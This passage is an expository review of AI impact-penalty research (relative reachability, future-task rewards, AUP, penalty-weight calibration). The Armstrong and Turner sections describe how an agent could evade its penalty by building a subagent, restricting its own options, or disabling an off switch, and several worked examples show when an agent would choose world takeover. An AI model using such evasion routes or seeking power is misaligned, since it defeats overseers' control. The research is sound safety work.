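Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the no-op with a reference action, such as a milder treatment. For a patient in state x, the agent maximizes

expected outcome of a − λ · P(outcome under a < outcome under a′)

where a is the chosen action and a′ is the reference action. The probability is the harm rate, the share of similar patients who would have done better under a′. In their example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but harms patients in half the cases. With surgery at the first stage and medication at the second, the total falls to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

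The researchers then learned treatment policies from simulated records of 8,916 HIV patients over 60 months, with four drug combinations, one of which served as the reference. A policy that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.27. With λ = 5, the outcome was between 5.09 and 5.25 and the harm rate between 0.08 and 0.11. The ranges reflect an assumption about how closely a patient's outcomes under two treatments would be related, which the data can't test because no patient receives both at once.

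A reference action suits medicine because doctors can usually name a cautious alternative. But it wouldn't protect the vase, because the harm rate covers only the outcome the designers already measure. Like the stepwise baseline, it also takes the patient's current state as given, including any harm from earlier treatment.

### Preserving future tasks

The future-tasks paper starts from the question of why side effects matter. If nobody would ever use the room again, a broken vase would make no difference. Krakovna and colleagues therefore assume that the agent will receive a second, unknown task in the same environment, perhaps to put flowers in the vase. They reward the agent for remaining able to do it. Each possible future task is to reach a particular state, and all n states are equally likely to be the goal. In the notation used for relative reachability, the agent's extra reward in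 state s is

bonus(s) = λ · D(s) · (1/n) · Σ over states y of Reach(s; y)

The factor D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it hasn't. This treats γ as the chance that the task continues for another step, so 1 − γ is the chance that the next task starts now.

On its own, the bonus encourages interference. Suppose someone is about to eat a sandwich, and the agent can either allow this or prevent it at every step. Once the person eats the sandwich, no future task can involve it. In the paper's two-state version of this choice, the agent earns a larger bonus by intervening unless the future task is much more likely to need the later state than the earlier one. With γ = 0.9, it would have to be at least ten times as likely.

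This leads to a precise definition of interference. The designers choose a baseline policy, such as always taking a no-op, and set the task reward to zero so that the task gives the agent no reason to depart from the baseline. If any other policy then earns more from the bonus than the baseline does, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent. It follows the baseline policy from the start of the episode for as many steps as the real agent has taken. Both agents then set out for the same future goal, and the real agent receives its reward only when both have arrived. If nothing in the environment is random, the bonus becomes

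bonus(s; b) = λ · D(s) · (1/n) · Σ over states y of min(Reach(s; y), Reach(b; y))

where b is the state the reference agent had reached. If the real agent is two steps from a goal and the reference agent is five steps away, then with γ = 0.9 the goal counts for 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, instead of 0.81. If the reference agent has let someone eat the sandwich, it can never reach a goal that involves the sandwich, so the real agent gains nothing by taking it. If the real agent breaks a vase that is whole in the baseline, it loses the bonus for every goal that includes the vase.

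The paper proves that this removes the interference incentive in environments without randomness. The real agent can't collect a reward before the reference agent arrives, so it can earn at most what it would get by following the baseline policy. In such environments, the method also creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Relative reachability subtracts Reach(b; y) − min(Reach(s; y), Reach(b; y)) for each state y, and the agent can't change the first term because the baseline runs from the start.

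The experiments again used Sushi and Box, along with a room that has a vase on the shortest path and two puzzles in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins. In the puzzles, the agent can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into positions from which it can't retrieve them. Collecting a coin is itself irreversible, so a reward for being able to return to the starting state doesn't help. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode in Sushi and of side effects per episode in the other environments.

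| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

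The exact method ran out of memory on the three-coin puzzle. The neural network could handle it, but allowed about one side effect per episode. The agents didn't need a simulator for the baseline, because they estimated the effects of a no-op from experience and assumed the state would stay the same wherever they hadn't yet tried one. None of the five environments included an open door or a reward that the agent could keep after undoing its work. The case for running the baseline from the start therefore rests on the worked example.

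The proof doesn't extend to random environments. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone walks into the room and knocks over a vase. The agent should let this happen when it is going to, and leave the vase alone the other 90% of the time. An average over both cases can't capture this requirement, because an agent that always stopped the visitor and then broke the vase itself 10% of the time would leave the vase's chance of breaking unchanged. Krakovna and colleagues would compare the agent with the particular history that was going to occur. This is possible in a simulator that can replay the same random numbers, but they don't know how to do it elsewhere. Filan found another gap in the definition, which requires the baseline policy to be best when there is no task but doesn't rank the other policies, which an agent with a task has to choose among.

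The reference agent starts at the beginning of the episode, so the method is much closer to the 2017 comparison than AUP is. In the comments on her July post, Krakovna compared the inaction baseline to an agent that was never deployed, and cited Armstrong and Levinstein. The resemblance is limited because the reference agent is idle rather than switched off, and because the bonus depends on what the agent could still do. The future-tasks paper leaves the choice of baseline policy to others, and notes that being switched off is hard to represent as a policy in an environment without a no-op.

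If the baseline runs from the start, the penalty also depends on how long the agent has been working, so it can't be calculated from the current state alone. One solution in the July post is to calculate a single penalty at the outset by comparing where the agent's whole policy leads with where inaction leads. This resembles the single penalty of 2017 and requires a model of everything the agent might do. Krakovna also worried on AXRP about agents that work for years, because the world in which such an agent never acted drifts further from the actual one and eventually hardly seems relevant.

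In the 2021 interview, Krakovna said she no longer thought the stepwise baseline was a good idea, but had no satisfactory replacement. She expected the best impact measure to keep the idea of preserving options, and thought it might need a baseline that nobody had invented yet. Researchers were still using the stepwise baseline in 2025, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*.

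## Armstrong's objections to the later penalties

In a comment on Krakovna's July 2020 post, Armstrong objected that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time, meaning that an agent with this penalty might give up reward now to restrict its later choices. He had already raised another objection to AUP, that an agent could escape the penalty by building a second machine to do its work. Both objections arise because AUP measures what the agent is able to do, which the agent can change.

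### A robot that gives up a direction

In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid receives a reward the first time it stands on a blue button, eight steps away. AUP has one auxiliary function, which gives a reward of p the first time the robot stands on a red button, seven steps away. If the robot moves from a square n steps from the red button to one m steps from it, the penalty is

p · |γⁿ − γᵐ|

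The direct route to the blue button passes within three steps of the red one and ends seven steps from it. The robot can stay farther from the red button by taking a 46-step detour, which takes it up to 30 steps away. If the penalties for successive steps are simply added up, most of the terms cancel, leaving a total of 2p(γ³ − γ⁷) for the direct route and 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) for the detour.

Armstrong then gives the robot a free action that prevents it from moving south for a number of turns. The robot has to go south to reach the red button, but not the blue one. Blocking itself incurs a single penalty, because the red button is now harder to reach. After that, the robot can walk to the blue button without further penalty, because it would have to wait for the block to end before reaching the red button whether it walked or stood still.

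Suppose the blue button is worth 10 and the red button is worth 1, with γ = 0.8 and λ = 1. The red button is three squares south of the middle of the direct route, and the block lasts 12 turns, so the robot would need at least 15 turns to reach the red button.

| Plan | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.000 | 0.417 | −0.417 |
| Direct route | 1.678 | 0.605 | 1.073 |
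| Block itself, then direct route | 1.678 | 0.175 | 1.503 |

The robot would therefore give up as much as 0.43 to block itself, so someone could take that much from it in exchange for a restriction that doesn't change where it goes. People usually restrict their future choices to stop themselves from doing something they would otherwise do, but this robot was never going to go south. The block only affects how well it could do if it pursued the red button, which is what AUP measures.

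Armstrong's argument covers the starting-state, inaction and stepwise baselines, though the title of his post names the first two and its opening names only the third. The figures above use the stepwise baseline. Under the other two, the formula compares the robot with one that stays seven steps from the red button, so the penalty recurs at every step when the real robot is closer or farther away. With the same numbers, the direct route incurs a total penalty of about 1.04. The robot would give up that much to make sure it could never reach the red button in fewer than seven steps.

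In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong concluded that the inconsistency comes from the deviation measure rather than from the stepwise baseline restarting at every step. AUP's auxiliary values assume that the agent chooses the best of its available actions, so they change when it gives one up. Relative reachability has the same feature, because it assumes the best available policy for reaching each state. Giving up an unused action doesn't change a penalty that depends only on the environment and on which states occur.

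Redefining the block doesn't solve the problem. If designers treated it as part of the state, the robot would still have the action "go south", but the action would do nothing. The robot would then be formally consistent, because it would no longer be restricting its actions, but it would still, for the same reason, put itself in a state where one of them was useless.

A reader suggested that something outside the agent could calculate the penalty as if the agent had no restrictions. The agent would gain nothing by restricting itself, but the penalty would miss a real loss of ability, such as a robot breaking its own legs. The reader added that if the outside calculator did take restrictions into account, the agent would need some way to report them. It could then report that it would never take any action with more than the minimum penalty. If the calculator relied on this report, it would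 leave out every other action, and the penalty would disappear.

Another commenter thought the incentive might sometimes be useful, because an agent that gives up general abilities while gaining the narrow ones its task requires is doing roughly what designers want.

### Building a second machine

A subagent is a machine that an agent builds and then leaves to act by itself. AUP's stepwise baseline never penalizes the agent for doing nothing, so once the agent has built a subagent, it can do nothing forever while the subagent pursues the task without restriction.

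Krakovna pointed out that this depends on the baseline as well as the deviation measure. Armstrong agreed in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, and showed that under the stepwise baseline an agent can use a subagent to get around every deviation measure, including the 2017 lists of variables. If the agent has just done nothing, the actual and baseline states are the same, so there is no difference to measure. In a random environment the two may differ, but then the penalty partly measures chance.

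The inaction baseline doesn't collapse in this way, because in that baseline the agent never acted and so never built anything. With this baseline, the result depends on whose abilities the deviation measure counts. An auxiliary value is the most that the agent could achieve, given how everything else, including the subagent, will behave.

Suppose the agent's value under an auxiliary function is 10 in the baseline. The agent builds a subagent, and together they could achieve 100. The subagent then holds the agent captive, allowing it only to do nothing or to ask for help with the auxiliary goal. The subagent is programmed to provide that help up to a value of 10. The agent's own value is therefore still 10, so the penalty is zero. The agent never asks for help, and the subagent carries out the task.

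The agent can't use the same trick to hide a loss. Working together, the agent and subagent can do at least as well as the agent can when the subagent behaves as programmed. If the pair could achieve only 4, the agent could achieve at most 4, and the measured loss would be at least 6. Limiting the agent's losses therefore also limits the pair's losses, but the same isn't true of gains.

Naiff and Goel report this asymmetry for what they call indexical measures, which refer to the agent's own abilities. Armstrong commented that the reverse would have been better for low impact. AUP penalizes gains to keep an agent from acquiring power, and a subagent gets around that penalty. Armstrong was nevertheless surprised that the penalty on losses remained effective.

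| What the measure counts | Can a subagent escape it under the stepwise baseline? | Under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, as in the 2017 lists | Yes | No |
| The agent's losses of ability, as in relative reachability | Yes | No |
| The agent's gains in ability, as in AUP | Yes | Mostly |

The last entry is "mostly" because the penalty still covers what the subagent actually achieves. If the subagent will collect 30 under the auxiliary function while the agent does nothing, the agent can get 30 by doing nothing, and the penalty is 20. The penalty therefore limits what the two machines will do rather than what the agent could do. In one of Armstrong's examples, it keeps the subagent from pressing a red button but lets it gain the ability to teleport.

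Relative reachability also protects less than the table suggests. Naiff and Goel point out that the penalty allows an agent to gain power, and that a powerful enough agent can take drastic actions while still being able to reach its goals. An agent that could rebuild any vase could smash them all and still reach every state it could reach before.

The escape works only if the subagent acts independently, since otherwise its actions count as the agent's own, and if building it does not incur a large penalty. Naiff and Goel consider these conditions loose, and add that the agent could persuade a person to do the work instead. In one of Armstrong's versions, a rock takes the subagent's place. The escape depends on something restricting the agent's later options, as the block did for the robot on the grid.

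### Krakovna's reply about rollouts

Krakovna regarded the subagent as another delayed effect, so she saw little point in testing the stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts. With rollouts, the penalty applied when the agent builds the subagent includes whatever the subagent would go on to do while the agent does nothing.

In Armstrong's example, the rollouts register nothing, because the only auxiliary function rewards the agent for pressing the red button itself, and the subagent never goes near the button. Krakovna suggested choosing auxiliary functions that any subagent would satisfy, such as one that rewards every state except the starting one. If the agent does nothing, the environment stays in the starting state and the agent never gets the reward. But building a subagent changes the state at least once, so the penalty applies.

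This works in a gridworld where nothing else moves. In a house, the state changes whether or not the agent builds anything, so the reward is given in both futures. Even in the gridworld, the function would react to a robot that moved one square and stopped.

Armstrong objected that the agent might build a subagent even if doing so triggers a penalty. Once the subagent is built, the penalty is zero, and an intelligent subagent can control the auxiliary rewards much more finely than most of the agent's own actions can. Building one might therefore incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the task. Doing nothing would incur an even smaller one, but designers will set the penalty so that the agent does something.

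He also argued that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent. The asymmetry then returns, and the penalty limits results but not abilities. Krakovna agreed that the baseline changes and explained why an agent might benefit. On a winding road, a stepwise penalty with rollouts can apply every time the agent steers away from a crash, but only once if the agent hands the wheel to a subagent. She considered this a general fault of rollouts that researchers needed to fix.

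Her reply only partly answers the objection. The penalty for building a subagent will reflect damage the subagent later does, if the auxiliary functions register that damage, but not power that the subagent acquires and doesn't use during the rollout. These arguments rest on examples Armstrong worked out by hand. Krakovna said in 2020 that she believed he was programming gridworlds to test them.

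### Turner's revised penalty

Turner accepted that a capable agent could gain power in ways that an auxiliary function didn't register. For example, it might build a machine that holds the agent back whenever it shows signs of pursuing the auxiliary goal. He proposed changing AUP to use the agent's own task reward as the only auxiliary function. An agent gains power in order to do better at its task, and it can't do better without increasing the ability that AUP would then measure.

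The revised penalty, from 2020, is

λ · max(V(a) − V(no-op), 0) / D

V(a) is the expected value, under the task reward, of the state that action a leads to. D is how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step and then acting as well as possible. V excludes the reward for the action itself, so the agent can collect rewards as they come. The penalty no longer counts losses of ability.

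Suppose an agent's best action leads to a state worth 10 and the no-op leads to one worth 9.9, with no immediate reward from either. Ignoring discounting, D is 0.1, so the best action incurs a penalty of λ × 0.1/0.1 = λ. Without the division, the penalty would be 0.1λ. The division addresses the single-step formula's failure in the off-switch gridworld, where the original agent disabled the switch at weights up to 1 and the revised agent did so only at weights up to 0.125.

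Turner argued that a subagent would now be self-defeating, because it could keep the penalty at zero only by preventing the agent from doing better at its task. A commenter replied that the formula compares the agent's actions with one another, so the subagent only has to make them all equally useful and can then pursue the task without restraint.

Armstrong described how an agent could also avoid a penalty while building the subagent. Suppose the work takes ten turns and is close to the best available plan. If the subagent is ready on time, it holds the agent still for one turn and then starts on the task. If the agent pauses for a turn and finishes late, the subagent starts at once. The task begins on the same turn either way, so working on the subagent is never worth more than pausing, and the penalty is zero throughout.

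Another commenter suggested replacing the no-op with a random action, so that the agent couldn't rely on one harmless choice. This fails if the agent has many possible actions, because it can arrange for nearly all of them to start the subagent working on the task.

Turner agreed that the problem remained, and that it came from agents restricting their own future actions. He pointed out that people had often called AUP doomed over faults that turned out to be fixable. Armstrong replied that people had just as often called an impact measure sound before he broke it. Turner thought it somewhat more likely than not that no clean solution existed.

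The revision also gives up much of what AUP was for. Krakovna imagined an AI in a biology laboratory that is rewarded for designing new viruses. The revised penalty would apply when the AI read biology textbooks, because they make it better at its task, but not if it let a virus escape and caused a pandemic, because that wouldn't help it design more. She didn't endorse the new version, and noted that Turner had tested it only in the off-switch gridworld. Turner accepted that it would do badly on ordinary side effects and said he had designed it for superintelligent agents, where he considered power-seeking the main danger.

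The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the underlying idea was clear. Turner had compared it to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, or buy steel that led to fewer defects.

### Measuring the world instead

Armstrong and Levinstein's measures avoid the subagent objection if designers keep the 2017 baseline, because they count changes in the world whether the AI or its subagent causes them. This includes the importance measure, which depends on what the AI expects to happen rather than on what it could achieve.

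An AI with a 2017 penalty can still build a subagent inside its box, because the variables the penalty measures don't change until the subagent does something outside. But the AI doesn't usually gain by building one. Armstrong's exception is a subagent sent so far away that its actions don't affect any of those variables, and the AI would have the same reason to go there itself. The 2017 penalties also give the robot on the grid no reason to block itself, because the world outside looks the same whether or not the robot can go south.

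This protection against subagents depends on a baseline that the AI can't change by acting. With the stepwise baseline, the 2017 lists fail as completely as AUP does. Designers who want the protection therefore have to go back to a baseline in which the AI never acted or never started, which brings back the problem of offsetting.

The 2017 lists of variables also lack AUP's early warning, because they register power only when acquiring or using it changes something on the list. A subagent that gained power without changing any of the variables could then take control of them. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a list so varied that no AI could do this. AUP's auxiliary functions usually aren't chosen for that purpose, so once a subagent has reduced AUP to a limit on results, Armstrong expected that limit to be easier to get around than the 2017 lists.

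According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), existing impact measures suit only fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because they require the state to be observable. The 2017 proposals formally avoid this requirement by using the AI's own probability estimates. But those estimates must then be right about what a subagent will do, even when the subagent is more capable than the AI that built it.

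Some later versions of AUP can come closer to measuring the world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of the auxiliary values. A function that scored the state of the world would include a subagent's effects, though designers would again have to decide which effects to score. The impact term in Nayebi's design already compares expected values, but its guarantees for tasks with many steps assume there is no unrestricted subagent.

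## Setting the weight of the penalty

The worked examples so far have assumed a value for the weight λ, such as 0.5, but the designers of a real AI would have to choose one. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think it is safe to use the obvious procedure, which is to start with λ so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI begins to do its task.

### Turning the dial down

Nobody knows the right value of λ in advance, or how quickly to approach it. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers might lower λ a million times while the AI does nothing, then skip past the safe values on the next step and make the AI dangerous.

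Suppose a modest plan has a task utility of 0.9 and a deviation of 1, while taking over the world has a utility of 1 and a deviation of 10. The modest plan scores 0.9 − λ, so it beats doing nothing when λ is below 0.9. The takeover adds 0.1 to the utility and 9 to the deviation, so it beats the modest plan when λ is below 0.1/9, or about 0.011. The agent chooses the modest plan when λ is between those two values.

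If the designers start λ at 1,000,000 and subtract 1 each time, the AI is still idle after 999,999 steps, when λ is 1. The next step reduces λ to 0, and the AI takes over. Halving λ each time works, because the 21st halving brings it to about 0.48, within the safe range. Halving can't skip this range because its top is 81 times its bottom, but it could skip a range whose top was less than twice its bottom.

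Armstrong and Levinstein say the central failure is that even a modest plan may have a large foreseeable impact once people hear that an AI has succeeded. This shrinks the range of safe penalty weights and can eliminate it.

| Deviation of the modest plan | AI does nothing | AI carries out the modest plan | AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ above 0.9 | λ from 0.011 to 0.9 | λ below 0.011 |
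| 5 | λ above 0.18 | λ from 0.02 to 0.18 | λ below 0.02 |
| 9.5 | λ above 0.1 | Never | λ below 0.1 |

In the last row, lowering λ would not help, however carefully it was done, so the 2017 paper goes on to exempt wanted effects from the penalty.

The safe range also depends on the task utility. Armstrong and Levinstein cap this utility so that no gain can outweigh every penalty, and they add that the AI should be able to get close to the cap without too much difficulty. Suppose the utility reaches its cap of 1 only at a trillion paperclips, and the modest plan makes a million. That plan's utility is then 0.000001, and with deviations of 1 for the modest plan and 10 for a takeover, the AI goes straight from doing nothing to taking over when λ falls below 0.1. If the utility reaches 1 at a thousand paperclips and the modest plan makes 900, a takeover can add only 0.1, as in the first example.

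### Lowering λ in attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues were more optimistic about this procedure. In the gridworld with the crate, AUP agents began to cause side effects when λ was small. They concluded that it seemed designers could lower λ until the agent behaved effectively, reducing the risk of deploying an agent that wasn't cautious enough. They loosely describe λ as the designers' belief about how wrong the task reward might be.

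Their experiments also suggested a starting value for λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal. Reaching the goal ends the simulation and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the deduction is exactly λ and the agent receives 1 − λ. At the default λ of 0.67 that is 0.33, but at 1.2 it is −0.2, so the agent does better by staying where it is. The threshold was the same in different gridworlds and with different random auxiliary functions.

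But the threshold depends on two features of those gridworlds. First, the task reward was 1. Turner and colleagues prove that if designers multiply the reward by a constant, they have to multiply λ by the same constant to keep the agent's best policy unchanged, so with a reward of 10, the threshold would be 10. Second, finishing the task ended everything else the agent could do. A delivery robot that goes on working after it drops off a box keeps most of its auxiliary values, so its threshold could be any value.

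The off-switch gridworld shows why it is dangerous to lower λ until the agent completes its task. The agent has to disable its off switch to reach the goal, and single-step AUP prevents this only when λ is above 1. Designers who started with λ at 2 would see no progress until they lowered it to about 1, and the first agent to succeed would do so by disabling its switch. Because this is a gridworld, they could then raise λ and restart.

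### When a safe first setting exists

*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, which Turner later posted under his forum name, TurnTrout (2020), explains when designers could choose a setting that works on the first try. It uses 1/λ, which can be thought of as an impact allowance that grows as λ falls.

Turner illustrates this with a choice between jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. The route averages $11.25 an hour, but someone who values an hour at $10 should still mow the lawn, because the route's three extra hours bring in only $25 more, or $8.33 an hour. Similarly, once an AI has a good modest plan, a catastrophic plan is better only if the remaining utility it would gain outweighs the penalty for its additional impact.

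The proof requires four numbers: the smallest impact of any catastrophe, the largest impact of any reasonable plan, and the utilities of the best and worst reasonable plans. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, catastrophes have an impact of at least 10, and reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1 and utilities from 0.4 to 0.7.

A catastrophe can gain at most 1 over doing nothing and incurs a penalty of at least 10λ, so the AI won't choose one if λ is above 0.1. The best reasonable plan gains at least 0.3 over any plan too poor to count as reasonable, and its penalty is at most λ, so the AI prefers it to all such plans if λ is below 0.3. Any λ between 0.1 and 0.3 therefore makes the AI both safe and useful.

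The lower limit can be reduced further. Compared with a reasonable plan worth 0.4, a catastrophe adds at most 0.6 in value and at least 9 in impact, so it is attractive only when λ is below 0.6/9, or about 0.067. The top of the safe range is then at least 4.5 times the bottom. If catastrophes had only three times the impact of a reasonable plan, neither calculation would guarantee a safe range.

These ratios don't determine a starting value unless the designers also know the units of impact. Turner points out that an allowance of 1 might already be dangerous. He suggests starting with an allowance equal to the impact of making one paperclip and increasing it by that amount each time. If one paperclip has an impact of 0.001, λ starts at 1,000, falls to 500, then 333, and is just below 0.3 at 3,334 paperclips. The first increase halves λ, and every later one reduces it by a smaller proportion.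 These steps therefore can't skip a safe range whose top is at least twice its bottom, in the way that moving λ from 1 to 0 did.

Donald Hobson, a commenter, argued for a fixed limit on impact instead of a penalty, using the example of a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Turner replied that utility in this setting can't exceed 1. He prefers a penalty because it tends to delay catastrophes. In the first example, a limit permits the takeover once the allowance reaches 10, while under a penalty the AI would choose it only at an allowance above 90. But a gap that large depends on the modest plan being nearly as good as the takeover. If the modest plan's utility were 0.2 instead of 0.9, the AI would carry out that plan at allowances from 5 to 11.25 under a penalty, and from 1 to 10 under a limit.

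Turner's argument addresses the 2017 worry about how fast to lower λ, but it addresses the central failure only by assuming that the impact measure already scores catastrophes well above reasonable plans. Turner accepts that designers would have to estimate the ratio informally, but thinks they would at least be reasoning about the right quantity. Some measures clearly don't score catastrophes that way. With the 2017 measure based on the largest change in any cell, killing everyone could produce a deviation of about 0.0000019, less than many useful plans would produce. Any λ high enough to prevent the killing would also prevent those plans.

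Designers may also lack the patience for thousands of small steps. Turner has written that competition encourages developers to cut corners on safety, and that the first developer to set the penalty too low could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

### Letting failures set the weight

William Overman and Mohsen Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts λ while the agent is working. The method builds on AUP but replaces the auxiliary values with scores from several evaluators. An evaluator can be anything that gives an action a number, such as a small language model or a simple rule. As in AUP, the penalty adds up how far each score for an action differs from the score for a baseline, here a cautious default action.

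The agent chooses the action with the highest utility minus λ times this penalty. The designers then observe a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 is a complete failure, and update the weight:

new λ = λ + step size × (loss − target)

With a step size of 0.5 and a target of 0.1, a failure adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45 to λ, and a safe step subtracts 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Nine safe steps therefore cancel one failure.

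Suppose an agent repeatedly has the chance to take a harmful action with a utility of 8, while the baseline action has a utility of 5. One evaluator gives the harmful action 5 and the baseline 9, and another gives them 6 and 8. The penalty is 4 + 2 = 6, so the agent takes the harmful action whenever 8 − 6λ is more than 5, which happens when the penalty weight λ is below 0.5. If λ starts at 0.2, the agent takes the harmful action immediately and λ rises to 0.65. Four safe steps lower it to 0.45, and the agent takes the harmful action again. λ then rises to 0.90 and needs nine safe steps to return to 0.45. From then on, the agent takes the harmful action every tenth step, which is the target rate.

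Overman and Bayati prove that after T steps the average loss is at most

target + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/step size + 1] / T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. In the example, λ̄ is 0.5 and λ₀ is 0.2, so after 100 steps the average is at most 0.1 + 1.6/100, or 11.6%. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

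It assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss, that the evaluators always score other actions differently from the baseline, and that the designers see each loss immediately. If losses can take up to 20 steps to appear, the limit after 100 steps rises to 31.6%. Delay matters less over longer periods, but if the designers consistently misobserve losses, the failure rate can stay permanently above the target.

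### Results in text adventures

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. The agent was Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each available action for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted violations beyond that minimum. The researchers ran every setting ten times in each game, for 100 steps per run. In the calibrated runs, the weight started at 0.

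| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed fairly close to the targets in both games. The 15% target reduced violations by about two fifths in *Hero of Kendrickstone* without reducing the reward, but in *Pendragon Rising* it reduced the reward by about a fifth. With a target of 10%, λ peaked at an average of 0.57 in the first game and 0.76 in the second, values that designers would have struggled to guess in advance. The zeros in the top row follow from the definition of the loss. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations,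 so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the judge makes mistakes that the researchers can detect independently.

Overman and Bayati also compared the method with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2. In their gridworld, the agent had to cross an area where animals were common in summer and rare in winter. At nearly the same violation rate, about 22.5%, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one. In a pair of 70-step runs, the adjustable agent harmed fewer animals than the fixed one in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), and slightly more overall. They consider the extra harm in winter acceptable because the adjustable agent explored nearly twice as many squares.

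### When one failure is too many

An average failure rate is a poor measure of safety when a single failure can be irreversible. One catastrophe in a thousand steps is a rate of 0.1%, far below any of the targets in these experiments. The loss in the text adventures also gives each type of violation the same weight, so an act of vandalism raises λ as much as a killing that violates no other rule.

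The update can make a rare catastrophe more likely, because every safe step lowers λ. An agent with a long record of harmless work would face only a very weak penalty when it first had the opportunity to do something dangerous. The general algorithm has no lower limit on λ. Five safe steps take it from 0.2 to −0.05, where the agent earns a bonus for actions that alarm the evaluators. Designers can prevent this by stopping λ at zero, as the researchers did in another experiment, but the evaluators have no influence when λ is zero.

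The guarantee also allows a run of failures at the start. Suppose a harmful action has utility 9 above the baseline, its penalty is 1, and λ starts at 0. With the same step size and target as before, each failure adds 0.45 to λ, so the agent fails twenty times before λ reaches 9. A very high starting weight avoids this, but safe steps gradually lower the weight, as with the 2017 dial, and here the signal to stop is a failure.

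Setting the target to zero would be safer. Safe steps would then leave λ unchanged, and the formula would limit the total loss over any number of steps to (λ̄ − λ₀)/step size + 1. In the example with the two evaluators, that is 1.6, which allows one complete failure. To be sure of none, the designers would have to know λ̄ and start at or above it, and at that weight the agent would take only the baseline action.

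Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with monitoring of individual actions. Turner's calculation is meant for such cases because it requires no failures, but designers must know in advance how much larger a catastrophe's impact would be.

### Value-free, safe and useful

Rohin Shah doubts that any setting of an impact penalty can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and still leave the AI able to do useful work. He notes that the first two are easy to achieve without the third. If a task is worth at most 1, designers can impose a penalty of 2 on everything except doing nothing. This requires no knowledge of human values and prevents the AI from causing any catastrophe, but the AI never acts. Without the penalty, the AI can do useful work but is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

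Shah doubted that there was a setting in between because the same event can be harmless or terrible depending on what people care about. If people had valued human superiority at games above almost everything else, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, would have been a catastrophe. A penalty that contained no information about values would have to treat AlphaGo the same way in that world as in ours. Turner remarked that nobody had yet named a goal that AUP ruled out completely, rather than just ruling out certain ways of reaching it. In response, Shah suggested the goal of designing a robot to care for elderly people. He expected that AUP would either prevent this or leave open some plan that led to catastrophe, such as one in which the design helped people build a dangerous AI.

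Turner, who had been working on the method for only two months, warned against mistaking "I don't presently see how to do it" for proof that it can't be done. He also argued that AUP takes account of human values indirectly. An action that would make people switch the agent off changes what the agent can achieve, so AUP penalizes it more.

Shah thought this might help, but only where people could react in that way. If an asteroid were approaching, the AI might know that people wanted it deflected and still be unable to act. And the more the penalty depended on people's approval, the less value-free it would be. He acknowledged that he hadn't proved his claim, but wanted anyone proposing an impact measure to explain why the claim didn't apply.

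Turner later wrote that Shah's three requirements were about right. He suggested thinking of a catastrophe as a situation in which people can no longer get what they want, because the agent has either put it out of reach or become too powerful to correct. This definition still refers to what people want, though it doesn't list those things.

The evaluators in Overman and Bayati's games openly give up the first requirement, since they are instructed to look for dishonesty, unfairness and other wrongs. Krakovna expressed a similar view about impact measures in general on AXRP (2021). Filan compared an AI that accidentally changes next year's weather with one that deliberately sends a hurricane into an important city, and asked how the two differ, other than in how much people care. Krakovna answered that a measure probably can't be both independent of human values and useful in the way people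 want.
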